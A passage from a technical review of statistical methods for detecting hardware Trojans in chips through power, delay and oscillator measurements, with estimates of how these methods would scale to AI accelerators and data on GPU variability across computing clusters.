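Lecomte and colleagues got better results two years later, in their 2017 study of 24 boards with 60 oscillators on each chip, mainly because they also measured the effect of a Trojan's extra logic while it was idle. Most detection methods at the time looked for the power that a Trojan's trigger draws as it switches.

The stand-in for a Trojan was a harmless 64-bit shift register placed around one of the oscillators. It took up 0.32 percent of the chip's surface. The table compares the register's effects on the oscillators' periods with the differences among unaltered chips.

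| Source of the difference | At the nearest oscillator | Across the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the block, at rest | 150 ps | 20 ps |
| Switching the block on | 9 ps | 5 ps |
| Process variation within one chip | more than 200 ps | |
| Process variation between two chips | | more than 500 ps |

The block changed how current flowed through the power wiring even when it was switched off. This lowered the supply voltage by about 12 millivolts next to the block and by 1 millivolt elsewhere. Switching the block on lowered the voltage by only another 0.5 to 0.7 millivolts. This is encouraging for screening, because a dormant Trojan of this kind would still leave a trace. But the trace was very local, and only one of the 60 oscillators changed strongly.

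The ranges in the table allow a rough estimate of d. In a normally distributed sample of 24, the highest and lowest values are on average 3.9 standard deviations apart, so a range of 500 picoseconds between chips suggests a standard deviation of about 130. The chip-wide shift of 20 picoseconds then has a detectability of 0.15. A three-sigma limit would flag about 0.22 percent of altered chips and 0.13 percent of unaltered ones, so it would be nearly useless for detecting this shift.

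The local shift is much easier to detect. An engineer can subtract each chip's average period from its 60 readings, which removes the difference between fast and slow chips. The Trojan raises that average by about 22 picoseconds, so 128 picoseconds of the 150-picosecond shift remain. Sixty normal readings span 4.6 standard deviations on average, so a span of 200 picoseconds suggests a standard deviation of 43. This gives d = 3, twenty times the chip-wide figure for the same alteration. The estimate could be too low, since the engineer could also subtract the variation that comes from the layout. But 60 oscillators give 60 chances of a false alarm, so with a three-sigma limit, about 8 percent of unaltered chips would have at least one oscillator above it.

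### Averaging over a whole lot

Because Lecomte and colleagues were checking whole lots, they could average over many chips, which reduces process variation in the same way that repeated readings reduce noise. For each oscillator position they calculated the average over the lot, minus the lot's average over all positions. These 60 values, with their standard deviations, form the lot's fingerprint. They compared it with the fingerprint of a reference lot that a designer would already have verified, using Welch's t-test at each position:

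w = (mean of reference lot − mean of new lot) / √(s²ref / m + s²new / m)

Here s is the standard deviation at that position and m is the number of chips in each lot. If the spread is the same in both lots, the expected size of w is d√(m/2), or 2.7d with 15 chips and 27d with 1,500. Averaging could therefore reveal shifts much too small to see in any one chip, provided all the chips carry the alteration and the lots would otherwise have matched.

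A designer still has to choose a threshold for w. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a test rejects one sound lot in twenty. The researchers considered this far too many for production, so they set the threshold from the data instead. A small Trojan should disturb only a few positions, so the others show how large w becomes through ordinary variation. The threshold was the average size of w at those other positions plus three to six standard deviations.

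One experiment compared 15 altered and 15 unaltered chips with a reference lot of 15. The test found an anomaly at oscillator 33, close to the added block. For the unaltered lot, w stayed between −2.04 and 2.04 at all 60 positions.

The researchers then drew 500 random lots of each size from 19 boards and calculated a success rate, which is the share of altered lots flagged minus the share of unaltered lots flagged. The success rate reached 100 percent for the 64-bit and 32-bit blocks within the available lot sizes. For the 16-bit and 8-bit blocks, it stayed below 20 percent with the ordinary t-test but rose above 80 percent with the adaptive threshold at four standard deviations. A threshold of three standard deviations produced so many false alarms that the success rate never passed 80 percent, even for the largest block.

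The success rates for the largest lots are probably too favorable. With only 19 boards, any two lots of ten or more must share some. At the maximum size of 19, both lots consisted of the same boards, so process variation largely cancelled out. A real inspector would compare different chips. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of process variation falls faster in their experiment than it would with independent lots.

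It is also uncertain how well the results carry over from FPGAs to chips with fixed circuits. An FPGA's transistors are already in place, so adding a block only configures them, whereas adding a block to a fixed circuit means manufacturing new transistors. The researchers mention an earlier attempt to repeat oscillator-based detection on a custom chip, which only partly confirmed the FPGA results. They suggest that an inaccurate on-chip counter was the cause.

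### Local and whole-chip measurements

A local sensor has to be close to an alteration to detect it. Lecomte and colleagues found that the compact five-gate oscillators could not easily detect blocks smaller than 32 bits once the blocks were a few slices away. A slice is an FPGA logic unit about 0.12 millimetres high. The team then built oscillators with 13 gates spread over a wider area. These responded less to a block right beside them but detected several small blocks that the compact version had missed. Fifty of them used 4.7 percent of the FPGA's resources, compared with 3.2 percent for the original 60. A commercial chip designer might well object to giving up that much space.

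Another method was to measure electromagnetic emissions from outside, averaging 10,000 recordings per chip. Emissions reveal changes in current, so this method could detect the block only when it switched. Its success rate was 98 percent for the 64-bit block, but it did not work well for smaller ones.

Simulation results also favor local measurements. *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Trojan Horse Detection via Side-Channel Analysis* (Dupuis, Di Natale and colleagues, 2014) compares a test circuit of 62,803 logic cells with a version containing a Trojan of 83 more cells, an increase of 0.13 percent. With the Trojan in the finished layout, total leakage power rose by 0.24 percent and dynamic power, which comes from switching, by 0.09 percent. The delays of the four signal paths connected to the Trojan rose by 3.7, 4.7, 17.9 and 23.6 percent. If each of these quantities varied by 5 percent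 from chip to chip, the path with the largest increase would have a detectability of 4.7, and leakage power only 0.05.

But an inspector does not know which four paths to measure. None of them was among the slowest paths, which determine the chip's maximum speed, so an ordinary speed test would have missed the change. According to Dupuis and colleagues, factories generally test only about 10 percent of the slowest paths for delay faults, and measuring every path on a chip is impractical. They also doubt that delay tests would work against an attacker who took simple steps to hide the change.

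Their results also show that simulations can mislead. When layout software inserted the same 83 cells automatically, the estimated dynamic power fell by 52.5 percent, which the Trojan itself could hardly have caused. Of the twelve earlier detection studies they reviewed, three simulated no process variation, and only two reported measurements on real hardware, both using FPGAs. Claims that a method detects a Trojan of a few gates therefore need careful reading. For example, Katte and Fernandez (2023), in *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis*, describe a study that reliably detected a dormant four-gate Trojan from currents at several power connections, but only in simulated chips.

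### Choosing inputs that enlarge the signal

The tester's choice of inputs affects both parts of d. Some inputs make a Trojan draw more current, and others make the rest of the chip draw less or behave more predictably.

Katte and Fernandez define sensitivity as the extra current from the Trojan divided by the current of the original circuit. If a Trojan draws 1 milliampere in a chip that draws 1 ampere, the sensitivity is 0.1 percent. If the tester can switch off everything except a block that draws 50 milliamperes, the sensitivity rises to 2 percent, but this is seldom possible because some blocks depend on others. Dupuis and colleagues describe related methods that choose inputs to maximize switching in one region and minimize it elsewhere, or that hold the inputs constant for several clock cycles so the legitimate circuitry settles. Trojan gates that do not switch add nothing to dynamic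 power, although they may still leak current.

Leakage also depends on the inputs. *Statistical Screening for IC Trojan Detection* (Gwon, Kung and colleagues, 2012) uses figures for a NAND gate, a basic logic gate with two inputs. The gate leaks 0.22 nanoamperes on average when both inputs are 0 and 13.1 when both are 1, about 60 times as much. The standard deviation also rises, from 0.08 to 16.8 nanoamperes. Each test vector, or combination of inputs to the chip, puts the gates in different states, so some vectors give much noisier readings than others.

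Gwon and colleagues screen the test vectors before judging whether a chip has been altered. They record the leakage current for each vector, then divide the vectors at random into groups. Within each group, they sort vectors with similar currents into bins and fit a normal distribution to each bin. They discard any vector whose current is more than one standard deviation below the bin's mean or more than two above it. The limits are uneven because leakage has a short tail of low values and a long tail of high ones. The remaining vectors give currents closer to what the design predicts, so there is less variation that could hide a Trojan. They classify the chip as altered if its current exceeds the prediction by a set margin for more than a chosen share of the vectors, always over half.

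The researchers tested the method on a simulated circuit of 100 NAND gates with 16 inputs (65,536 possible vectors). They simulated ten unaltered chips and ten chips with each of five Trojans, which ranged from one to five gates. Without screening, they could not eliminate false alarms at any margin they tried. With screening, false alarms disappeared once the margin reached 1.2 standard deviations, and the method missed 60 to 85 percent fewer Trojans. Some Trojans of one, two or three gates still escaped detection. Ten unaltered chips are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because seeing no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent.

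Gwon and colleagues also combine the verdicts from several chips. If the false-alarm rate for one chip is p, the probability that exactly r of Q unaltered chips are flagged is

P = C(Q, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)^(Q − r)

where C(Q, r) is the number of ways to choose r chips out of Q. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, five flags among ten chips have a probability of 0.0015, so an alteration in the common design is a much better explanation than chance. Like the lot fingerprint, this test assumes that the chips are all altered in the same way.

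Applying these ideas to an accelerator would be harder. Gwon and colleagues could test every possible vector on their small circuit, but they acknowledge that this is impossible for a circuit as large as a CPU. An accelerator's manufacturer can use built-in test circuitry to control individual blocks, but a buyer can mostly choose only which programs to run, and each program makes millions of gates switch at once.

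### Combining several parameters

A Trojan adds current without making the chip faster, so a mismatch between current and speed can reveal it, as with the slow but leaky chip described earlier.

Katte and Fernandez use an 8-bit counter as an example Trojan. It raises a chip's current markedly, but process variation hides the increase, because a slow chip with the Trojan can draw exactly as much current as a faster chip without it. Plotting current against maximum frequency separates the two.

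An engineer can put a number on the mismatch with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a chip lies from the centre of the population after allowing for the correlation between parameters. For two parameters it is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the chip's distances from the two means in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation, which is 1 if the parameters always move exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

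Suppose chips draw an average of 100 milliamperes, with a standard deviation of 5, and their maximum speed averages 1,000 megahertz, with a standard deviation of 50. The correlation between current and speed is 0.95. A chip that draws 100 milliamperes but reaches only 900 megahertz has average current and a speed two standard deviations below average, so it would pass a three-sigma limit on each. Its Mahalanobis distance is 6.4. If current and speed are jointly normal, about one unaltered chip in a billion would be at least that far from the centre.

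The gain depends heavily on the correlation ρ between current and speed. Once the engineer allows for speed, the remaining standard deviation of the current is σ√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.6 milliamperes here instead of 5. This makes any extra current 3.2 times as detectable. With a correlation of 0.5, detectability would rise by only 15 percent.

Narasimhan, Du and colleagues (2012), in *Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis*, simulated this method on an arithmetic unit and an encryption circuit. With parameters varying by up to ±20 percent, they report a detection resolution of 1.12 percent. They combine the method with functional tests that can activate some Trojans too small for their current to be distinguished from the variation. Lecomte and colleagues point out that the maximum frequency is hard to measure accurately in practice, and Dupuis and colleagues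 note that the method still fails when a Trojan's effect is smaller than the remaining variation.

Measuring more parameters does not always make an alteration easier to detect. Smith (2022), in *An OmniVariate Approach to Semiconductor Reliability*, a presentation for the test-software company Galaxy Semiconductor, warns that the Mahalanobis distance performs poorly as parameters multiply, and uses data with 1,156 of them. For an unaltered chip with p independent, normally distributed parameters, the squared distance D² averages p and has a standard deviation of √(2p). A shift of six standard deviations in one parameter adds about 36 to D². With two parameters, D² has a standard deviation of 2, so this increase is unmistakable, but with 1,156 parameters the standard deviation is 48, and the increase is within normal variation.

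The engineer also needs more chips than parameters to calculate the distance in the usual way, so with a wafer of 50 accelerator dies, the engineer could use only a few dozen parameters. Principal component analysis can reduce the number of parameters by combining those that vary together, but Smith cautions that it isn't designed to find outliers and may lose them. The engineer would probably do better with a few combinations chosen for physical reasons, such as current against speed.

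### From small circuits to an accelerator

The circuits in these experiments are tiny compared with an AI accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors, so what follows about accelerators is inference from proportions. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues observe in *Self-Referencing* that existing side-channel methods lose sensitivity as the design grows. According to Katte and Fernandez, a Trojan's effect on supply current becomes negligible when the Trojan is smaller than about 0.1 percent of the circuit. In a chip with 50 billion transistors, that would be 50 million transistors.

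Suppose such a chip draws 100 watts at idle, with a standard deviation of 2 watts between chips, and each transistor contributes equally. An alteration of 1,000 transistors would add 2 microwatts, giving a detectability (d) of one millionth. To reach d = 3, it would have to add 6 watts, which is the draw of 3 billion transistors. Even the 1.12 percent resolution that Narasimhan and colleagues report would correspond to 560 million transistors.

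Local sensors would reduce these numbers, but perhaps not enough. The Spartan-3E that Lecomte and colleagues used measures roughly 7 by 7 millimetres, so matching the density of their array on a die the size of an H100 would take about 1,000 sensors. Each would cover 50 million transistors that together draw 0.1 watts. If the spread within each region were again 2 percent, an alteration would need about 3 million transistors to reach d = 3. An alteration of 1,000 transistors would have d = 0.001, and a comparison of lot averages would need about 32 million chips in each lot to bring w to 4. These estimates are probably optimistic, because smaller regions usually vary more in percentage terms than a whole chip.

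Smaller transistors vary more, which makes an alteration harder to detect. According to figures that Dupuis and colleagues cite, the standard deviation of the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, rose from 4.7 percent in a 250-nanometre process to 16 percent at 45 nanometres. Current accelerators use much finer processes. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) adds that side-channel signatures are spatially coarse, especially in large chips with several power or clock domains, so even a detected anomaly is hard to trace to particular circuitry.

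Recent studies give figures for some alterations, though not on the manufacturing processes used for the newest accelerators. *HAMLOCK* (2025) examines Trojans in accelerator circuits for several neural networks. The Trojans increased area by at most 0.1 percent and power mostly by less than 0.05 percent. If the spread in power is 5 percent, a 0.05 percent increase gives a d of 0.01. The exception was the circuit for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, where power rose by as much as 3.4 percent, which would give a d of about 0.7. The paper attributes this larger increase to how that accelerator was built, and argues that manufacturing variation would make the smaller increases in the other circuits almost impossible to detect.

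*LIB-TRAP* (2026) studies tampering with a standard cell library, the set of ready-made gates designers use to build a chip. It compares altered and unaltered designs for a 32-nanometre process and for Sky130, an older open process. It keeps the designs below 100,000 gates to make any side-channel evidence easier to see, but the differences in power and delay still stay within three standard deviations of process variation.

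Small features can still make alterations hard to find after a chip is opened. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) compares vias, the vertical connections between layers, which an inspector can use to identify gates in images. Gate designs became harder to tell apart as features shrank, most sharply between 40 and 28 nanometres, and the paper predicts that the trend will continue. It also reports that Trojan detection from images worked well at 90, 40 and 28 nanometres where software could extract the vias reliably.

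The trace depends on whether an alteration is active as well as on its size. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) distinguishes the subtle footprint of a dormant Trojan from the pronounced change in power when it becomes active. Some published alterations add no circuitry, and others stay electrically quiet until triggered. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, simulated 200 unaltered chips and 200 with a dormant Trojan of this second type, and the power readings of the two groups overlapped completely. When they activated the Trojan, some altered chips still drew less power than others in which it was dormant. Comparing each chip with its own earlier readings removed the effect of process variation and made the increase visible, but only while the Trojan was active.

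## Choosing what a suspect chip is compared with

Whether a chip stands out depends on what the engineer compares it with. An accelerator that draws 106 watts looks odd beside unaltered ones that average 100, but ordinary if all the others carry the same alteration. The engineer can compare a suspect chip with chips already shown to be unaltered, a simulation of the design, the rest of its lot, or another region or earlier reading of the same chip. Each comparison relies on an assumption that some kinds of tampering would make false.

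### Golden chips

A golden chip is a chip known to be unaltered, used as the standard for judging others. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed finding golden chips by dissecting a small sample. An inspector runs tests on a few chips of the same design and records a side channel, such as power, to create a fingerprint of the design. The inspector then takes those chips apart and checks them against the design files. If they match, the fingerprint is valid, and the inspector can test the remaining chips against it without damaging them.

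Dissection destroys the golden chips, so they have to be measured first and can't be measured again later, for example with a better test program or at a different temperature.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the statistical part of their method on simulated power readings from circuits performing RSA encryption. The Trojans ranged from 1.4 percent of the circuit's size down to 0.01 percent, and they drew so little of the total power that simple comparisons failed. The researchers therefore used a Karhunen-Loève expansion, a close relative of principal component analysis, which splits the recordings into separate patterns of variation. Process variation dominates some of these patterns but hardly affects others, where a small Trojan can show up. With process variation of 5 percent, the method could detect a Trojan that was 0.12 percent of the circuit's size. False alarms began to appear with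 a Trojan of 0.01 percent and process variation of 7.5 percent.

In a chip with 50 billion transistors, those two Trojans would correspond to 60 million and 5 million transistors. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design. Current accelerators have hundreds of times as many transistors.

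*Reconciling the IC test and security dichotomy* (Sinanoglu, Karimi and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment on a simulated wireless encryption chip. The two Trojans tested took up about 0.02 percent of the digital circuitry and leaked the encryption key through tiny changes in the amplitude or frequency of the radio signal. The researchers simulated 200 clean chips and 100 with each Trojan, and measured the transmission power for six blocks of data. All the readings met the specification, and the groups overlapped completely. Principal component analysis separated them, and an ellipsoid drawn around the clean chips excluded every altered chip.

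The boundary also rejected no clean chips, but the researchers drew it around every clean chip in the sample, so it could not have rejected any of them. The result therefore gives no false-alarm rate for clean chips outside the sample.

A clean sample is weak evidence about the rest of the lot. If 1 percent of the chips carry a Trojan and the inspector dissects ten, there is a 90 percent chance that all ten are clean. If 10 percent carry it, the chance is still 35 percent. Du and colleagues object to destructive testing because an attacker may alter only a small subset of the chips. The objection is weaker against fingerprinting, which uses the dissected chips only as a clean standard and still tests the other chips individually.

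Golden chips may also be hard to get. Vakil, Behnia and colleagues (2020) point out in *LASCA* that only one or a few foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) offer advanced manufacturing processes, and the designer may trust none of them. A small production run at a trusted foundry usually costs too much, and foundries' processes differ so much that a golden chip from one cannot serve as the standard for chips from another. For an accelerator, the remaining option is to dissect chips from the suspect foundry, which requires trusted design files and images sharp enough to show the circuit.

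### A simulation corrected by process monitors

A designer can predict how a clean chip should behave without having one, by simulating it with the process model that the foundry releases once the process is ready for production. Vakil and colleagues explain that the foundry adds a safety margin to this model and then keeps improving the process to raise yield and cut costs, so real chips increasingly differ from the model. Every clean chip would therefore look anomalous when compared with the original simulation.

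Liu, Huang and Makris (2014) proposed correcting the simulation with process control monitors, which are small test structures on the die or in the kerf, the strip between dies that the saw removes. Engineers use them to measure, for example, transistor speed on that part of the wafer. They simulate many clean chips under different process conditions to learn how the side-channel fingerprint depends on the monitor readings. They then use readings from the real monitors to predict the range of fingerprints that clean chips from those wafers should have. Because a simulation produces few extreme chips, the method also models the tails of the distribution before drawing a boundary around the trusted region and treating any chip outside it as suspect.

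The method assumes that a Trojan changes the circuit but not the monitors. It also assumes that the monitors and the circuit respond to the manufacturing process as the simulation predicts.

*Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, a dissertation that covers this method, reports that measurements on real silicon confirmed it. Such confirmation is rare in this field. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded research, describes 40 manufactured copies of a wireless encryption chip in one clean version and two Trojan versions. In *Hardware Trojans In Wireless Cryptographic Ics*, Liu, Jin and Makris (2013) also measured 40 chips, made in a 0.35-micrometre process that dates from the 1990s.

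Tampering is relatively easy to detect in a radio chip. According to the dissertation, the signals in analog and radio circuits are closely correlated, so a modification is very likely to disturb them. The grant summary adds that an attacker can read a leak only if it follows a regular pattern, which statistical methods can find. An accelerator Trojan that corrupts a calculation on a rare trigger need not leak anything, so it might leave no such pattern.

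Vakil and colleagues criticize monitors because there are few of them and they track the process only roughly. A monitor can show that a chip is fast overall, but it cannot accurately show how each type of gate and each layer of wiring came out. Power measurements also reveal only fairly large Trojans.

Their alternative uses the chip's own signal paths as monitors. A neural network learns to predict the difference between each path's simulated and measured delay from 48 features of the path, such as its predicted delay, number of gates and length of wire in each metal layer. A Trojan affects only a few of the thousands of paths, so the network mostly learns the general process drift, and a path that the Trojan slows down should still stand out. The engineer sorts the chips into fast, normal and slow groups, averages each path's delay over many chips in a group, and flags a path if its average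 differs from the expected delay by more than four standard deviations of the network's error.

In simulation, this approach detected close to 90 percent of the Trojans. It used no golden chips and assumed that every chip carried the Trojan. The researchers had no manufactured chips, so they imitated process drift. They made all transistors about 5 percent faster or slower and changed the capacitance of the wiring by 5 percent, which is probably more regular than real drift.

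Only someone with the design files can use a simulation as the reference, which rules out most buyers and probably a treaty inspector. Buyers of packaged chips can't measure the monitors in the kerf either, because these are removed when the wafer is cut. The foundry normally supplies the monitor readings, so a designer who suspects the foundry would have to arrange independent measurements before the wafers are cut.

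### Another region of the same chip

Self-referencing compares one part of a chip with another part of the same chip. It works because much of process variation affects the whole chip at once. If a region has n gates switching and each draws an average current c, the region draws n × c. On a fast chip c is larger everywhere. Du and colleagues compare two regions, A and B, through what they call the region slope:

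S = (I_A − I_B) / I_A = (n_A × c − n_B × c) / (n_A × c) = (n_A − n_B) / n_A

The current per gate cancels, so S depends only on the design.

Suppose region A normally draws 50 milliamperes and region B draws 40, which gives S = 0.20. On a chip whose transistors all draw 10 percent more, the currents are 55 and 44, and S is still 0.20. If a Trojan adds 2 milliamperes to region B of an average chip, B draws 42 and S falls to 0.16. The change in S reveals the Trojan, but the 42 milliamperes alone would not, because region B can draw 44 on a Trojan-free chip.

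Variation that differs between the regions does not cancel. If B's transistors draw 5 percent more than A's, B also draws 42 milliamperes and S is again 0.16, as with the Trojan. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing neighbouring regions, which usually have similar transistors. Random differences between individual gates largely average out. If single gates vary by 6 percent, the average of 50 gates varies by about 0.85 percent, and in the researchers' simulations 50 switching gates were enough. But Lecomte and colleagues measured FPGAs that varied nearly half as much within one chip as between chips, so self-referencing can leave considerable variation.

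Du and colleagues simulated 500 clean chips and 500 altered by a Trojan that took up less than 0.01 percent of the area. For an arithmetic unit, they detected 94.1 percent of the altered chips, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent. For a digital filter, they detected 93.4 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent. At those rates, a lot of 1,500 clean chips would produce about 14 false alarms for the arithmetic unit and about 34 for the filter.

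They also tested ten FPGAs from one lot, each configured as a small processor. Two of the ten contained a Trojan occupying 0.08 percent of the area, and both stood out clearly. They set the limits using all eight clean chips, so the two clean chips in the final test must have been among those eight. The experiment therefore shows that the Trojan was visible but provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

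It also shows that this version of self-referencing still depends on golden chips or simulation. Comparing two regions removes much of the process variation, but the engineer needs one or the other to know what S should be.

Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022), in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, avoid golden chips by comparing signal paths that pass through the same types of gate. The delays of two such paths rise and fall together from chip to chip, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. A Trojan that adds a gate to one path moves the chip's point off the line, even while the Trojan is dormant. The method found every Trojan, with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent, in simulations of standard benchmark circuits where the threshold voltage varied by up to 15 percent within a chip and 20 percent between chips.

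If a path has no twin, the designer has to add one before manufacture. The method also misses any Trojan that does not change a path's delay.

Self-referencing might work well on an accelerator because the chip contains many copies of the same processing core. Du and colleagues suggest extending their method to chips with several cores. The engineer could run the same program on each core in turn and compare the currents. But if the attacker altered the layout that all the cores share, every core would contain the Trojan, and comparing them would not reveal it.

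### Earlier readings from the same chip

A chip can also be compared with itself over time. Forte, Bao and Srivastava propose using the thermal sensors already present in many systems to detect the change in power and heat when a Trojan becomes active, and they tested this in simulation. The comparison removes the effect of process variation, as it did with Jin and Sullivan's simulated chips.

Comparing a chip with its own earlier reading assumes that the Trojan was dormant during that reading. If it was active from the start, its effect is part of the baseline. The workload and cooling also have to be the same for both readings, and if the readings are months apart, the engineer has to allow for ageing.

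Earlier readings from the same chip could be more useful for detecting substitution. If the manufacturer measured each accelerator before shipment and the buyer repeated the tests on arrival, a substitute with the same serial number would probably give a different pattern of readings. The same process variation that hides small Trojans would help to identify the chip. The buyer would need an honest factory record and closely matched test conditions, and the comparison would not reveal alterations made before the first measurement.

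### When the rest of the lot carries the same alteration

Comparing a chip with its lot-mates requires no golden chip, no design files and no earlier record, but it does require most of the lot to be unaltered. Let x be what a chip would read without an alteration, μ the lot's mean without it, and δ the amount that the alteration adds. If every chip carries the alteration, the distance from the mean is

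z = ((x + δ) − (μ + δ)) / σ = (x − μ) / σ

The shift cancels, so an alteration that added 10 watts to every accelerator would leave the list of outliers exactly as it was.

The same thing happens gradually as the altered share of a lot grows. In this table, unaltered chips have a standard deviation of 2 watts and the alteration adds 6 watts. The distances are from the mean of the whole lot, in standard deviations of the whole lot.

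| Share of chips altered | Average altered chip | Average unaltered chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.85 | −0.03 |
| 10% | +2.01 | −0.22 |
| 50% | +0.83 | −0.83 |
| 90% | +0.22 | −2.01 |
| 100% | 0 | none left |

If 50 percent of the chips are altered, a plot of the readings would have two peaks, which an engineer might notice even though an ordinary outlier limit would flag almost no chips. If 90 percent are altered, the unaltered chips look like the suspicious ones. The median and median absolute deviation (MAD) also fail once more than half the chips are altered.

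### Comparing one lot with another

Testers can compare an entire lot with something outside it, such as the verified reference lot that Lecomte and colleagues used in their t-test.

The trouble is that lots also differ for honest reasons. Suppose idle power has a standard deviation of 2 watts among the chips of one lot, and the averages of honest lots have a standard deviation of 1 watt. With 1,500 chips in each lot, the sampling error in the difference between two averages is

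2 × √(2 / 1,500) = 0.07 watts

Two unaltered lots would typically differ by about 1.4 watts, which gives a test statistic of about 19. An alteration that adds 0.3 watts to every chip would give a statistic of only about 4, though even that looks decisive. The test correctly shows that the lots differ, but not why. Measuring more chips makes an alteration look more significant, but it does the same for differences between unaltered lots.

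The engineer should instead judge the new lot by how much trusted lots vary, and 0.3 watts is about a fifth of the typical difference between them. Estimating this variation requires many trusted lots, and the number of chips in each hardly matters. With ten lots, the estimated standard deviation between lots would have a standard error of about 24 percent of its value.

Differences between lots matter less when the effect is large. Sinanoglu and colleagues describe a test to tell used chips from new ones, using 313 signal processors from different production lots. The researchers took 49 measurements of each chip when it was new and at four points during burn-in, which ages a chip quickly. A classifier trained on half of the new readings then correctly identified every chip as new or aged. Burn-in evidently changed the readings by more than the lots differed. However, the new and aged groups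 were the same chips, from the same lots, whereas a buyer's suspect chips might come from a lot that was not in the training data. A Trojan that adds a few thousand gates would also have a much smaller effect than ageing.

Earlier production is a useful reference only if it was clean and the process has stayed the same. The foundry's improvements gradually shift the readings of later lots, and the designer may correct mistakes with new masks, which can change the readings abruptly. If the attacker altered the masks before the first production lot, no earlier lot is clean, and all the lots match. The engineer could ask the foundry whether it changed anything, but would then be relying on the party under suspicion.

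Looking at the pattern of readings within each chip helps somewhat. Lecomte and colleagues subtracted the lot's average over all regions, which removes a benign change that slows every region equally and leaves a local alteration visible. But Vakil and colleagues note that process drift changes the delays of different paths by different amounts, so part of a benign change remains too.

Simulation avoids the need for a clean lot, but its errors have the same effect as ordinary differences between lots. If the corrected simulation is wrong by 1 watt, averaging over 1,500 chips will measure that discrepancy very precisely but won't show whether it comes from the model or the chips.

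A production lot that differs from the others is a reason to dissect one of its chips. If every chip has the alteration, the inspector can open any of them without using statistics to choose.

### Whether anyone can alter a single chip

How much this weakness matters depends on who alters the chips and when. Many researchers assume that a foundry would alter all of them. *Hardware Trojans* (2021) describes an attacker at the foundry who adds, deletes or modifies gates by changing the masks. Vakil and colleagues assume that the Trojan is in every manufactured chip, and Lecomte and colleagues consider an attack on a single device unrealistic. But Du and colleagues take seriously an attacker at the foundry who selects a small subset of chips to alter.

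The way a foundry prints chips mostly supports the assumption that alterations are shared. One mask prints the same pattern repeatedly across a wafer, so changing the pattern on a single die would require a special exposure. An attacker could print some wafers with a second, altered mask, but would have to pay for it and hide its use from the people who run the line. A mask for small chips often carries several copies of the design, and the attacker could alter just one of them. This would not work for the largest accelerators, because a single die fills nearly the whole area that a mask can print. For these chips, the smallest group an attacker could practically alter with a mask is probably one wafer.

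Dynamic limits calculated from that wafer alone would miss such a change, but the wafer might still stand out from the others in its lot.

After the wafer is cut, an attacker can alter or replace chips one at a time, and untouched chips from the same lot then make a good reference. If the attacker replaced a whole shipment, the buyer would need to compare its chips with ones that took a different route.

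The table shows what each reference can reveal, assuming that the effect is large enough to measure.

| Reference | Alteration in every chip | Alteration in some chips | Alteration in one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden chips | Dissecting the sample reveals it directly | Stands out if it exceeds the variation between chips | Same as for some chips |
| Corrected simulation | Averaging over chips helps, down to the error of the simulation | Averaging dilutes it, so each chip needs its own test | Stands out only if it exceeds the variation between chips |
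| Rest of the lot | No chip stands out | Harder to see as the share grows; past half, clean chips look odd | Most favorable case |
| Other lots | Visible if larger than honest differences, unless those lots share it | Diluted in the lot's average | Practically invisible in the average |
| Another region of the same chip | Visible if the regions compared do not share it | Same as for every chip | Same as for every chip |
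| Earlier reading of the same chip | Visible only if it was absent or dormant at the time | Same as for every chip | Same, and can also reveal a swapped chip |

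## What the variation among AI accelerators in service shows

A company that runs accelerators in a data center can compare each chip's readings with the chip's own earlier readings and with those of thousands of other chips doing the same work. It can do this without golden chips, design files or lot records, which it usually doesn't have.

Built-in sensors report temperature, power draw and clock frequency (cycles per second). Counters record errors in memory and on network links. The operator can also time a standard program on every chip and check that the results match. Chip makers provide these readings for maintenance. Although the published studies use them to find slow or faulty hardware, those studies are the best evidence of how much accelerators differ in practice, and therefore of how large an alteration's effect would have to be to stand out.

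### Speed and power in five clusters

*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) draws on over 18,800 hours of data from more than 90 percent of the GPUs in five American computing clusters. Each cluster used a single GPU model. The largest, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s. The other four had between 216 and 416 GPUs each. Longhorn and Vortex also used V100s, Frontera used Nvidia's RTX 5000 and Corona used AMD's MI60.

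Every GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 100 times. The running time varied by 9 percent on Longhorn and Vortex, 8 percent on Summit, 7 percent on Corona and 5 percent on Frontera. The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. Over the whole study, the average variation was 8 percent. The largest variation, 22 percent, came from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on four GPUs at once, where the worst outlier was 3.5 times slower than the median.

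These percentages leave out the outliers. Sinha and colleagues took the range that holds the middle half of the readings, extended it on each side by 1.5 times its width, and divided the width of the extended range by the median. In a normal distribution the extended range spans 5.4 standard deviations, so a variation of 8 percent means a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent. An alteration that slowed a chip by 5 percent would have a detectability of 3.4, and a three-sigma limit would catch about 64 percent of chips slowed by that much.

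The spread depends heavily on the program, as the results from Longhorn show.

| Program | Main demand on the GPU | Variation in speed | Variation in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Arithmetic | 9% | Most GPUs within 5 watts of the limit |
| Training ResNet-50 on four GPUs | Arithmetic | 22% | 104% |
| Training BERT, a language model | Arithmetic and memory | 8% | 87% |
| LAMMPS, a molecular simulation | Memory | Under 1% | 20% |
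| PageRank, which ranks the points of a network | Memory | 1% | 22% |

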